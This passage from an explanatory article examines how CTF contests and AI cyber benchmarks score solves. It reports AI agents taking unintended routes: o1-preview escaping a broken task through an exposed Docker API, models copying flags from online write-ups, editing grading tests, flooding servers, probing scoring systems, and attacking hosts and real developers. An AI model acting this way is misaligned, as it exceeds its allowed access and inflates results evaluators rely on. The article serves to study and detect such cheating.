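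To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. A system with half its submissions wrong lost about 6% of its points, and one with 90% wrong lost about 66%.

Patches needed more checking than crashes, because a patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw. DARPA gives the example of a program that frees the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that frees memory would stop the crash but isn't a reasonable repair. Each patch therefore had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had collected for that vulnerability, and still pass tests of the program's normal functions.

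Even DARPA's checks may let bad patches through. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the 63 planted flaws in their study. It produced patches that passed the study's automatic checks for 53 of them, but human reviewers rejected 20 of those patches. The automatic checks were simpler than DARPA's, so the contest's error rate may have been different.

### What AI entrants have to show

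DARPA collected records of how each system used its language models but awarded points for results. Teams chose what to upload, so the records were incomplete, and Zhang, Park and colleagues usually could not work out why a system had succeeded or failed on a particular vulnerability.

In one contest at CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, teams use language models to solve CTF challenges, either by working with the model or by building an agent that works alone. Teams may not use public write-ups or outside code. To score, each team must submit its complete conversations with the model or an unaltered transcript of its agent's work, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers then check that the flag follows from the recorded steps. If the correct flag appears in the record without explanation, the team gets no points for that challenge.

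The contest needs such a rule because the organisers of its 2025 standard track gave teams the flags along with the challenges so that they could check their answers. Submitting a flag therefore did not show that a team had solved the challenge. Solves made up only 30% of the 2025 score, with 50% for creativity and 20% for the presentation.

The rule requires a visible path, which need not be the author's. If an agent looked for forgotten files in the bookshop and recorded how it found the backup, the rule as Xi and colleagues describe it would not take away the team's points.

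Michael Debono of the security company OtterSec thinks better evidence won't be enough. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, a 2026 post, he argues that AI models now solve most Jeopardy challenges on the first attempt. Since each solve earns the same points however a team gets it, he thinks the rankings increasingly measure who can pay for the most AI use. OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for contests that try other formats. It also develops rCTF and has added features for this kind of scoring, so it has an interest in the change.

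Some contests have responded with steeper point curves, so one challenge that only humans can solve may decide the result. Debono prefers challenges that score teams against each other. In one he ran in June 2026, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write bots to beat the other teams' bots. One team noticed a weakness in a rival's bot and kept attacking it from above. Debono praised the team, since the purpose of the challenge was to find an edge that nobody had planned. He admits he doesn't know how to bring this format to web, cryptography or binary exploitation challenges.

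### The case for "a solve is a solve"

Many players would let the team keep its points, because every team had the same time to attack the same bookshop and could have looked for a backup file. The team that looked was more observant that day, and a real intruder would also have taken the file.

After the CODEGATE final, one of LC↯BC's players argued on practical grounds that organisers should ask every team for every exploit or ask nobody. Teams expect a flag to prove a solve, so a player may have deleted the exploit after using it. The exploit may also have worked by luck and never work again. If organisers ask only some teams for proof, they have to decide whom to suspect. CSAW's organisers ask everybody, but they had only 22 valid submissions to review in the 2025 standard track, whereas Genovese's qualifying round had more than 1,400 teams.

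These are good reasons to think that the ranking is fair, but they don't show that it measures any particular skill. The Order of the Overflow argues that without its mistakes the 2020 final would have been different for every team, so nobody can say who would have finished where. That is acceptable for a contest, which only has to name a winner under conditions that everyone shared. But nobody can tell from 15 equal scores of 275 which teams can perform an SQL injection.

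The AI Cyber Challenge shows that a ranking can be a poor measure of any single skill even when nobody takes a shortcut. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of that lead to the later phases of the final, when the systems of Team Atlanta's closest rivals had stopped working. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, had the second-highest score for proving vulnerabilities but finished sixth, largely because a bug in its software kept it from submitting patches properly.

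## The unplanned routes AI agents have taken

An AI agent's shortcut can mislead a developer about how dangerous a model is. Before releasing the models o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, OpenAI (2024) tested them on more than a hundred CTF challenges and rated both low risk for cybersecurity. Its *o1 System Card*, the safety report released with the models, also contains an early public account of an agent capturing a flag by an unplanned route.

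### A challenge that never started

The agent ran on a version of o1-preview without the final safety training. It had to find and exploit a vulnerability in software running in a separate container, an isolated environment that holds a program and its files. The container failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's test set-up.

The agent could not connect and suspected a fault in the network's name lookup. It scanned the network with nmap, a standard tool for finding machines, and found Docker's control interface, which a configuration mistake had left open on the machine hosting the test. The agent used it to list the containers, recognised the broken one and briefly tried to work out why it wouldn't start. Then it launched a new copy of the container with a start command that printed the flag file, and read the flag in the copy's logs.

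OpenAI called this reward hacking, meaning that a model finds an easier way to reach its goal when a task is vaguely specified or a bug has made it impossible. It described the behaviour as benign troubleshooting of the sort it expects from a model. It also saw elements of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. The agent had gained control of Docker on the host only because it could not reach its goal otherwise. OpenAI added that its set-up had remained secure because it did not rely on Docker to contain the agent.

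OpenAI does not say in this account whether it counted the attempt as a solve. It defines the objective of each task as recovering the flag, so an automatic check would presumably have accepted the attempt.

The same card reports that a near-final version of o1-preview completed 2.5% of the professional challenges and the final version 7.3%, but neither completed any of the college-level ones, which is odd if the professional ones are harder. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes this to the professional set being much larger and more varied, and adds that most of the solutions the two models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge called for an advanced Python technique, and the model solved it with a simple one that appeared in none of the public solution guides. OpenAI mentions no deduction for these solves.

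OpenAI gave the models 12 attempts at each challenge and required only one success, which made shortcuts more likely to count. An agent that finds a particular shortcut in one attempt out of ten has a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 12 attempts.

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had not observed the same reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks with the finished o1 model. It gave no count of such cases in the cybersecurity section of either model's system card, so the two models are hard to compare.

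### What CAISI found in its old logs

CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, made the first broad search for such cases in late 2025. It searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes from three benchmarks: Cybench, a private version of CVE-Bench (described below), and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. AI models flagged suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers then confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported.

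*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's summary of the review, sorts the cases into two classes. In solution contamination, the agent reaches the answer using information the test was not meant to make available. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic scoring check without doing the task.

Looking up a write-up of the bookshop challenge would be contamination, which CAISI describes as using information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. Unplugging the server would be gaming the grader if the scoring program only checked whether the shop had gone offline. The forgotten backup file is harder to classify because the challenge's author did not intend to expose it, but real websites do leave such files accessible.

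CAISI confirmed four Cybench solves that relied on solutions found online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough with a command-line tool, searched it for "HTB", which begins every flag in that contest, and submitted the flag it found. CAISI found no such solves by the other models it checked, including Claude Opus 4, three versions of Claude Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1.

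Blocking the internet would not have prevented every case. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a task configuration file, which the test's builders had accidentally left accessible. CAISI does not report how many agents used the file.

Hamin and Edelman put the Cybench cases at 0.3% of logs. If each of the four solves was one log, CAISI had between about 1,140 and 1,600 logs. That total includes logs in which the agent failed to get the flag. If agents had found the flag in a fifth of the logs, the four cases would make up 1.5% of the solves, which is the figure that matters for interpreting a score.

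CAISI found both classes in SWE-bench Verified too. o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly repairing the program. In one, it switched off the check that was failing.

### Producing the effect without the flaw

Some hacking benchmarks have no flag. *CVE-Bench* (2025) uses working copies of web applications with flaws from CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The agent must cause a specific effect on the server, such as changing the database or making the site unresponsive, and a program monitors the server for that effect. The scoring is based on the assumption that only an agent that has exploited the flaw can produce the effect, much like the assumption in a CTF that only a skilled player can produce the flag.

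CAISI's private version had 15 tasks, some public and some of its own. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o, produced the required effect without exploiting the assigned flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was meant to write a specially formatted request that would send the server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding. That might satisfy a real attacker who wanted the site offline, but flooding works on many servers and requires no understanding of the assigned flaw.

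These cases made up 4.8% of the logs, 16 times the rate on Cybench. They were concentrated in particular tasks, and at least three tasks had unintended solutions that more than one model found. This suggests the weaknesses in those tasks mattered at least as much as any one model's tendencies.

The benchmark's developers had also found loopholes. In one type of task, the agent has to make the web application contact a server that it should never contact. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe a fairly complex task of this type, in which the attacker has to build a malicious website. An agent based on GPT-4o, which they considered relatively weak at reasoning, solved it consistently. The scoring program only checked whether anything had contacted the forbidden server, and the agent had contacted it directly instead of making the web application do so.

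Zhu and colleagues changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application. Success rates on the three affected tasks fell by up to 10%.

The second loophole involved time-based SQL injection. The site never displays the results of the attacker's query, so the attacker adds an instruction to pause if a guess about the data is right. If the site takes five seconds longer than usual to reply, the guess was correct. By repeating this, the attacker can extract the data piece by piece.

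The old scoring program checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. But a query might look up a user called "jjrH" and put the pause in a second condition. If no such user exists, the database skips the second condition. The command still appears in the log, so the agent passes, although the database never paused and the agent learned nothing.

Agents now have to extract data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Some of the drop may be due to the tasks being harder rather than the loophole being closed, because an agent could cause a real delay and still fail to use it to extract data.

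Zhu and colleagues also found simpler mistakes. Two tasks treated a failed login as a success, and another let anyone open the administrator's page without a password.

### Shortcuts that failed

In CAISI's logs, agents tried to solve tasks in unintended ways far more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, all 14 models in CAISI's chart guessed at the flag on at least one task, and some guessed in more than half of their attempts, but no guess was right. The models combined words and clues from the task description. For example, an agent attacking the bookshop might try BOOK{sql_injection}.

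Cybench and CVE-Bench give agents a copy of the target's source code so that they can study it and test attacks. Several models edited that copy to remove protections or make it easier to exploit, most often o4-mini and o1 on CVE-Bench. CAISI presumes that they were trying to change the version on the remote server, which the edits could not affect.

On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the tests used to grade their work, for example by changing the expected output. o4-mini did so eight times. The edits failed because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

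On a benchmark that didn't restore its tests, the same edits could have earned passes. A count of successful shortcuts therefore depends on how many holes the evaluators have closed as well as on how often agents look for them. On its own, the 0.3% on Cybench could mean either that the agents rarely tried shortcuts or that the test had few that worked.

CAISI also cautions that, because it used old logs, the benchmarks covered different sets of models, and some models had more runs per task than others. If a model takes a shortcut in one run out of 20, the chance that the shortcut appears in the logs is 5% with a single run on a task and 40% with ten. A model with more cases in CAISI's charts may therefore just have had more opportunities. The software could also miss cases, and the human reviewers would not have caught them because they checked only the cases it reported. Hamin and Edelman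 therefore call their percentages lower bounds.

### Larger counts in 2026

Most evaluators who published counts in 2026 found many more unplanned solutions. Lee and colleagues added web search to an existing agent and ran it on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which draws on a university contest. The agent's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or about 62 extra solves across the three models they used.

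A review of the logs found 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 and used a write-up in the other eight. Cheating could therefore account for the whole improvement, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway. For a challenge called 1nsayne, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained the flags for the entire collection, and had it print the flag.

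Lee and colleagues had told their agent to begin each challenge with a web search, so their count shows how much internet access can raise a score rather than how often agents search unprompted. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Every Model Cheats*. The team, from the security company dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The agents had web search tools and, in the first round, no instructions about cheating. AI and human reviewers then audited every transcript.

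In that round, 21 of the 22 models attempted a shortcut at least once. The models captured 210 flags, 78 of them (37.1%) in runs that involved some form of cheating. GPT-5.4 captured ten flags, two of them in clean runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 captured 19, eight of them in clean runs. Nearly all the cheating was by web search.

Kouremetis and colleagues define cheating broadly, however, and counted any search that contained the contest's name, even if the agent found no write-up and solved the challenge itself. They attribute the whole gap between raw and clean scores to cheating, but the results of their second round cast doubt on that. In that round, they told the models to solve the challenges legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The 21 models with valid runs in both rounds captured 205 flags in the first and 204 in the second, while clean solves rose from 130 to 174.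 Many of the agents that looked for a write-up could apparently have got the flag without one, or perhaps remembered it from training, which an audit of searches and commands would not catch.

Each model had only one run at each task per round. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's result could vary by about four of the 23 tasks by chance, so the totals are more reliable than individual models' scores.

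In a third round, agents received a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure. Shortcut attempts by web search fell from 161 runs in the first round to 25, but attempts to find the answer inside the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Agents searched the disk for files with "flag" in the name, read the test's own configuration files, or queried the fixed internal address that gives cloud machines their login credentials. Seven models that made no such attempts in the first round did so in the third.

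The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models 475 times each in its own cyber tests and counted the runs in which they tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, which works out to 67 runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the agents searched for solutions online, probed the scoring software for the answer, or attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on.

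AISI counts an action as cheating only if it breaks a stated rule or goes out of scope. An unplanned route inside the target, like the bookshop's backup file, would not count. AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in them.

One of AISI's tests repeated what OpenAI had seen in 2024. AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for a way in. It even tried to reach AISI's own systems through an outside service.

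The counts measure different things, as the table shows. Kouremetis and colleagues cite Meerkat, an April 2026 study, as the closest precedent to their own.

| Evaluator | Test | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybench | Solves that used an answer found online | 0.3% of all runs |
| Meerkat | Cybench | Solves that used public write-ups or overwrote tests | 3.4% of solves |
| Milner and colleagues | Cybench | Flags with neither a demonstrated attack nor accepted reasoning behind them | 31.0% of flags |
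| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench tasks, no rule against shortcuts | Solves in runs with any attempted shortcut | 37.1% of solves, 15.4% of runs |
| AISI | Its own cyber tests | Attempts that broke a rule or left the scope | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |

As a share of all runs, the dreadnode figure is about 50 times CAISI's. Kouremetis and colleagues offer several explanations, including their broader definition and the lack of an instruction against cheating, which other evaluators may have given by default. But CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had not told its agents to avoid looking up Cybench flags or walkthroughs either. The broader definition probably explains part of the difference. The newer models may also contribute, as may the search tools, since CAISI's agents had to reach the internet through ordinary commands.

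### Whether stronger models do it more

CAISI's Cybench results suggested that the problem would grow. Only o3 and GPT-5, both relatively recent and capable at the time, managed to find solutions online, and GPT-5 did so more often. NIST also cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

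In 2026 studies, Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how many tasks a model solved and how often it tried to cheat, and AISI saw no clear trend either. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. It tested only five models, all strong, so it could have missed a trend across a wider range.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2026 studies measured how often models tried unintended solutions, while CAISI's Cybench chart showed which models succeeded with them. A weak model may try as often as a strong one but fail more. There are exceptions, since GPT-4o needed only a flood of random data to succeed on CVE-Bench.

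### What evaluators have changed

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cyber tests, agents can install software and visit a list of approved websites. CAISI kept this limited internet access because agents also used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation or to look up known factorizations in FactorDB during cryptography challenges. CAISI has also rewritten its task rules and is adopting the repaired CVE-Bench. Some newer benchmarks also check how the agent got the flag. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a captured flag counts only if an AI judge also finds that the agent used the assigned vulnerability.

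Developers have been slower to report such checks. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published reports of the four developers in their study that evaluate cyber skills (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and found none that described auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated attempts from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its cyber scores.

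AISI has left internet access on in some tests to match a real attacker's conditions. After agents in one such test targeted real developers in July 2026, AISI searched around 40,000 of its old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI also built Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated network where an agent must carry out an attack of many steps. AISI gave it stronger defences than its earlier ranges and did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Every successful attack used an unplanned path, and AISI counted each one as a solve.

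## Checking which route was taken

Zero Energy had no planned route to compare solves with. Most hacking benchmarks do assign the agent a particular vulnerability, but the flag alone does not show whether the agent used it. Some evaluators add a check for this to the automatic scoring, and others have a person or an AI model review what the agent did.

### A new flag for every run

The easiest check is to change the flag. Suppose the bookshop's set-up program puts a new random flag in the staff_notes table at the start of each run. An agent that memorized BOOK{read_between_the_lines} in training, or copies it from a write-up, will submit a wrong answer. So will an agent that downloads a backup the author made last week, which contains an old flag.

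Even when the flag is new, the agent can copy the method just as easily from a write-up that explains the injection step by step. New flags would have made the copied answers in Lee and colleagues' web-search experiment useless, but the agent might then have followed a write-up instead, as it already did in a few cases.

The new flag also has to stay secret. If the set-up program writes it to a log or configuration file that the agent can read, the agent gets the current flag without attacking anything.

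*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, also checks where the attack took place. For an SQL injection, the agent submits its attack, and the scoring program tests whether the attack can read a random string from the database. The program then compares the address attacked with the one in the benchmark's reference solution. Suppose the bookshop's order-tracking page also had an injection flaw that the author had not planted. An attack there would read the random string, but the program would reject it because the reference solution attacks the search page.

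This check needs no judge model, but it doesn't distinguish between two flaws at the same address. If the search page also had a sorting menu that sent its value straight to the database, an attack through the menu would pass the check.

For later stages of an attack, the program checks each machine for marker files. If a task requires administrator access, the markers have to be in the administrator's folder. A marker shows how much control the agent gained, but not which flaw it used.

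### Running the attack against a repaired copy

A differential test runs the same attack against a flawed and a repaired version of a program. The bookshop's author could copy the shop, repair only the search box in the copy, and replay each player's attack on both. The injection gets the flag from the original and fails on the copy, so it earns credit. The backup download works on both, so it doesn't depend on the flaw she repaired.

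*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and there is no flag to capture. The researchers then run that input on the versions from before and after the repair, both built with sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program with an error report when it misuses memory.

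| Version before the repair | Version after the repair | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Runs without a crash | Credit | The input triggered the assigned flaw |
| Crashes | Crashes | No credit | The input triggered another flaw, or the repair was incomplete |
| Runs without a crash | Either | No credit | The input missed the assigned flaw |

The test is more reliable the more closely the two versions match apart from the fix. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and updates its copies daily. Developers can make many changes in a day, so the researchers searched the last day's changes for the first one after which the original input no longer caused a crash. If they had compared versions a day apart, an attack on any other flaw fixed that day would also have earned credit.

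A single repair can still block more than one attack. The median repair in CyberGym changes seven lines in one file, but the largest changes 3,456 lines. If a large repair also blocks an attack on a neighbouring flaw, the agent gets credit for the wrong flaw. CyberGym excludes cases where the developers described several fixes in one change, which should make this less common.

The test can also reject a correct answer. Suppose an input triggers the assigned flaw and would trigger a second flaw later in the program. In the old version, the sanitizer stops the program at the first flaw. In the repaired version, the program gets past that point and crashes at the second, so the agent gets no credit even though it did what the task asked.

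An incomplete repair has the same effect, because the assigned flaw can still crash the repaired version. Wang, Shi and colleagues found 18 incomplete repairs by comparing error reports from the two versions and examining the most similar ones by hand. In each case, they replaced the repaired version with the first later one that fully fixed the flaw.

The test's most awkward result is that an attack on a flaw that survives the repair scores zero, the same as an input that does nothing. Agents in the study produced 759 inputs that crashed the repaired version, and 35 of those still crashed the latest version of the software, in some cases through flaws that nobody had reported before. The software's maintainers would probably rather learn of one of these flaws than see an agent reproduce one they had already fixed.

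The rule still makes sense for CyberGym, which measures whether an agent can reproduce a particular flaw from its description. In the benchmark's main setting, the agent has only the unrepaired version, so it can't check whether the repair stops its crash.

Differential tests are harder to apply to full exploits than to crashes. An exploit often depends on exactly where a program keeps its data in memory, and a small repair can move that data. An exploit that used some other flaw might then fail on the repaired version only because the data had moved, and the test would wrongly give it credit. The problem is likely to be worst in the Linux kernel. *ExploitGym* reports that a change of version or settings there can force an attacker to use a different strategy.

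### Asking a judge model which flaw the agent used

ExploitGym, released in May 2026, uses a judge model instead. It has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent shouldn't have.

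Each target has its own newly generated flag, which the agent should be able to reach only by running code in this way. In the tasks based on ordinary programs, the target runs under an account with few privileges, and a separate helper program can read the flag. The agent has to take control of the target and make it run the helper.

The researchers also closed some easier routes. They removed the standard V8 test program's built-in commands for opening files and running system commands. They left out programs that let users run scripts with access to files or system commands, because an agent could get the flag with one line of script. In the kernel tasks, they put the flag on a separate disk that even a process with administrator rights inside its own sandbox can't open. Agents could install software packages but couldn't browse the web.

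None of this ensures that the agent uses the assigned flaw. Old versions of real software often contain other flaws, some of them easier to exploit, and an agent may know about them from training. When an agent captures a flag, a judge examines the attempt to determine whether it used the assigned flaw. The judge is also an agent, because this takes several steps of searching and reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview's successful attempts averaged more than 200 model calls.

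The judge receives the full transcript, the task materials and every file the agent produced, and decides whether the exploit relied on the assigned vulnerability. An exploit fails if it used a different flaw or only reproduced a known public exploit.

To test the judges, the researchers sampled 59 attempts that had captured a flag. Two of the researchers independently labelled whether each exploit reached and triggered the assigned flaw, then settled their disagreements. They excluded one attempt that both were unsure about. Of the remaining 58, 30 had used the assigned flaw and 28 had not.

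They tested two judges against these labels. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, matched the human label every time. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, matched 56 of 58, and both of its mistakes were passing exploits that had used an unrelated flaw.

For most of the benchmark's results, both judges examined every captured flag. The researchers accepted the verdict when the judges agreed and had human reviewers decide when they didn't. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 tasks (93.9%), so people decided the other 19.

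The judges can agree and still be wrong. They read the same evidence with the same instructions, and if both make the same mistake, no human sees the case. The GPT-5.5 judge's perfect record is reassuring, but a judge with a 5% error rate would still get all 58 right about one time in 20.

Judges also read text that the tested agent wrote. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a recurring weakness of benchmarks, because that text can persuade a judge to give a better score. An agent that keeps naming the assigned flaw in its notes might convince the judge that it used that flaw, even if its exploit uses another. The exploit files help because the judge can compare the agent's claims with the code.

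### How judge errors change a score

The experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which the researchers ran with Anthropic, used only the Claude judge. Without a second judge, no disagreement could send a case to a human reviewer. The Claude judge had also passed 2 of the 28 unrelated exploits.

Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags. The judge accepted 157 as successes and rejected 69 as unintended solves. ExploitGym does not include a correction for the judge's mistakes, so the estimate below is rough and based on the paper's small validation sample.

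In that sample, the judge caught 26 of 28 unrelated exploits. If it caught the same share on Mythos Preview, where it rejected 69 exploits, the real number of unrelated exploits was about 74 (69 × 28 ÷ 26). About five of the 157 exploits it accepted would then have used an unrelated flaw. The corrected figures would be about 152 successes and 74 unintended solves.

Two mistakes in 28 is weak evidence about the judge's true error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Mythos Preview would have 156 successes at the low end of that range and 136 at the high end. It stays ahead of GPT-5.5, which came second with 120, across the whole range.

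The estimate also assumes that the judge never rejects an exploit that used the assigned flaw. It rejected none of the 30 such exploits in the sample. But on the 313 tasks that both judges scored, their disagreements split about evenly, so the Claude judge was sometimes stricter. The human reviewers' decisions in those cases were also roughly balanced. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of genuine successes and passed 2 in 28 unrelated exploits, the corrected number of successes would be about 160, higher than the published number. The sample is too small to show whether the published score is slightly too high or too low.

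### How CAISI reviews transcripts

People can also read the transcripts, but they can't read enough of them, and CAISI points out that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. At the 0.3% rate of successful cheating it found on Cybench, someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have a 74% chance of seeing no cases.

CAISI therefore has AI reviewers choose the transcripts for people to read. Each reviewer gets a list of the known ways to cheat on a particular benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The list also has a category for anything else, and the reviewer can separately mark a case as an unintended solution.

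CAISI deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too much. It might tell them to flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged transcripts, threw out the false alarms and revised the instructions. A false alarm takes a little of someone's time, but if the reviewers miss a case, nobody reads it. To speed up the reading, the reviewers listed the numbers of the messages that had prompted each flag. CAISI kept the human verdicts to test later versions of the system.

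Several models review each transcript. During development, CAISI used disagreements between the models to find unclear instructions. The finished system combines their scores, so one model's occasional mistake matters less and each case gets a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no.

If three model reviewers each miss one real case in five and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one real case in 125. Models trained on similar data probably miss similar cases, so the gain from using three is likely to be smaller.

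The reviewers became much more reliable on CTF challenges once CAISI gave them the intended solution. Challenge authors hide flags in so many ways that reviewers had been mistaking planned routes for shortcuts. Without the intended solution, for example, a reviewer could easily mistake the planted password in Cybench's MOTP task for a leak.

CAISI took this information from the benchmarks' own solution scripts and write-ups. It asks benchmark developers to supply solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format. Because models might see these solutions in training or find them during a test, it suggests sharing them only on request or making them harder to scrape. CAISI also had to tell the reviewers whether each attempt had succeeded, because they struggled to work this out from the transcript.

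Clearer rules for the tested agents also reduced the reviewers' false alarms. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt told agents not to look up more information about the vulnerability, though CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code. The prompt also didn't state that they had to use the assigned flaw. The new prompt allows agents to download the source code, forbids looking up exploits or detailed analyses, and warns that agents will fail if they get the required effect without using the assigned flaw.

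CAISI thinks evaluators can find and discard attempts that break the rules by hand if they are rare. If they are common, it recommends adding a judge to the scoring to fail them automatically.

Like Kouremetis and colleagues' audit, CAISI's review can't catch an agent that remembers a write-up from training.

CAISI also recommends publishing transcripts so that outsiders can check them. SWE-bench's developers publish the transcripts behind its leaderboard. When somebody discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's version history, other people could use the transcripts to work out how much this had affected the results. Evaluators who use private tests may be unable to publish transcripts, but they can still describe their set-up and how they reviewed the attempts.

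### Making the reviewer cite its evidence

An AI reviewer can make a plausible accusation that the transcript doesn't support. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HackDetect, a system that checks each accusation against the saved records.

HackDetect uses the benchmark's documentation to work out what the agent was allowed to use and what should have stayed hidden. It then flags suspicious passages in the transcript. Like CAISI's, this first filter is designed to flag too many.

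A judge model examines the passages one at a time and answers whether the test exposed something that could raise the score, whether the agent used it, and whether the scoring program gave credit for the result. The judge calls a score misleading only if all three answers are yes. It must cite the exact file and lines for each answer, and HackDetect rejects any citation to a record that doesn't exist. The judge can open the saved files but can't run commands or change anything.

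Suppose an agent in the bookshop found the backup file, left it unopened and carried out the injection. HackDetect would record that the test had exposed the backup but would not mark the score as misleading.

It is harder to tell whether an agent used a write-up. If an agent reads one and then carries out the injection, the transcript looks the same whether it learned the method from the write-up or already knew it.

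Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of those from FrontierScience, an OpenAI benchmark. Their definition includes reproducing a published answer. One agent, asked to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers, submitted the best known design, which was already public. The saved record contained no attempt to search for a design, and the judge called the full score misleading. A benchmark with public answers will therefore tend to have a high rate even if its agents do nothing a person would call cheating.

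### Auditing a test before anyone takes it

All of these checks come after an agent's attempt. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that evaluators should look for shortcuts earlier, because reviewing every attempt is expensive and detectors are unreliable. They turned past incidents into a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark developers, covering, for example, how well the test separates the agent from the scoring program and what permissions the agent has. Zhu and colleagues used another list, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, when they repaired CVE-Bench.

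Working through a list by hand takes time for every new or revised benchmark, so Wang, Li and colleagues also built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to do it. The agent first studies how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then searches for weaknesses, guided by the patterns from the earlier incidents. Finally, it tries to build an attack that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The attack has to work through the benchmark's official scoring process and may use only information and actions available to a model during a real test, so a successful attack shows that a model could exploit the weakness in a real test.

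The researchers tried BenchJack on ten benchmarks for skills such as programming and using websites, none of which was a collection of CTF challenges. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and reached almost perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. One of them was SWE-bench Verified, where the scoring system restores any tests that an agent edits. BenchJack got around this by adding a new file, which the scoring system left in place.

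The researchers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, almost all the original attacks stopped working. But running BenchJack again revealed new ones, and the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others had basic design flaws. In some, the agent and the scoring program ran in the same environment, so small repairs couldn't keep the agent away from the scoring. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of repairs brought the share of tasks BenchJack could cheat on below 10%, and on two of them it fell to zero.

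The scoring of a CTF challenge is harder to cheat because the scoring program only compares two strings. An audit like this would be more likely to find flags that the agent could reach without an attack. Cybench had one such flag in cached data and another in a configuration file, and a search for answers within the agent's reach might have found them before any model did.

This kind of audit is less likely to find an unplanned solution to the challenge itself, such as the z3 shortcut in Wii Phit, where nothing was wrong with the scoring or the isolation and the solver still had to find the primes. To find one, evaluators would need to give the auditing agent the planned solution and ask it to reach the flag another way.

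Even then, they would learn only what that agent could find. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts both when building a benchmark and whenever testing a new model, because a new model may find a route that earlier ones missed.

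## Ways to count an unintended solve

Once reviewers have sorted an agent's flags into intended and unintended solves, the evaluator still has to turn them into a score. Suppose she gives an agent ten challenges, including the bookshop. The agent solves four by the intended route, gets two flags another way, one of them from the forgotten backup, and fails the other four. She could reasonably report 60%, 40% or 50%.

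### Three formulas

Let N be the number of tasks, I the number of intended solves and U the number of unintended ones.

- The flag count credits every captured flag: (I + U) ÷ N.
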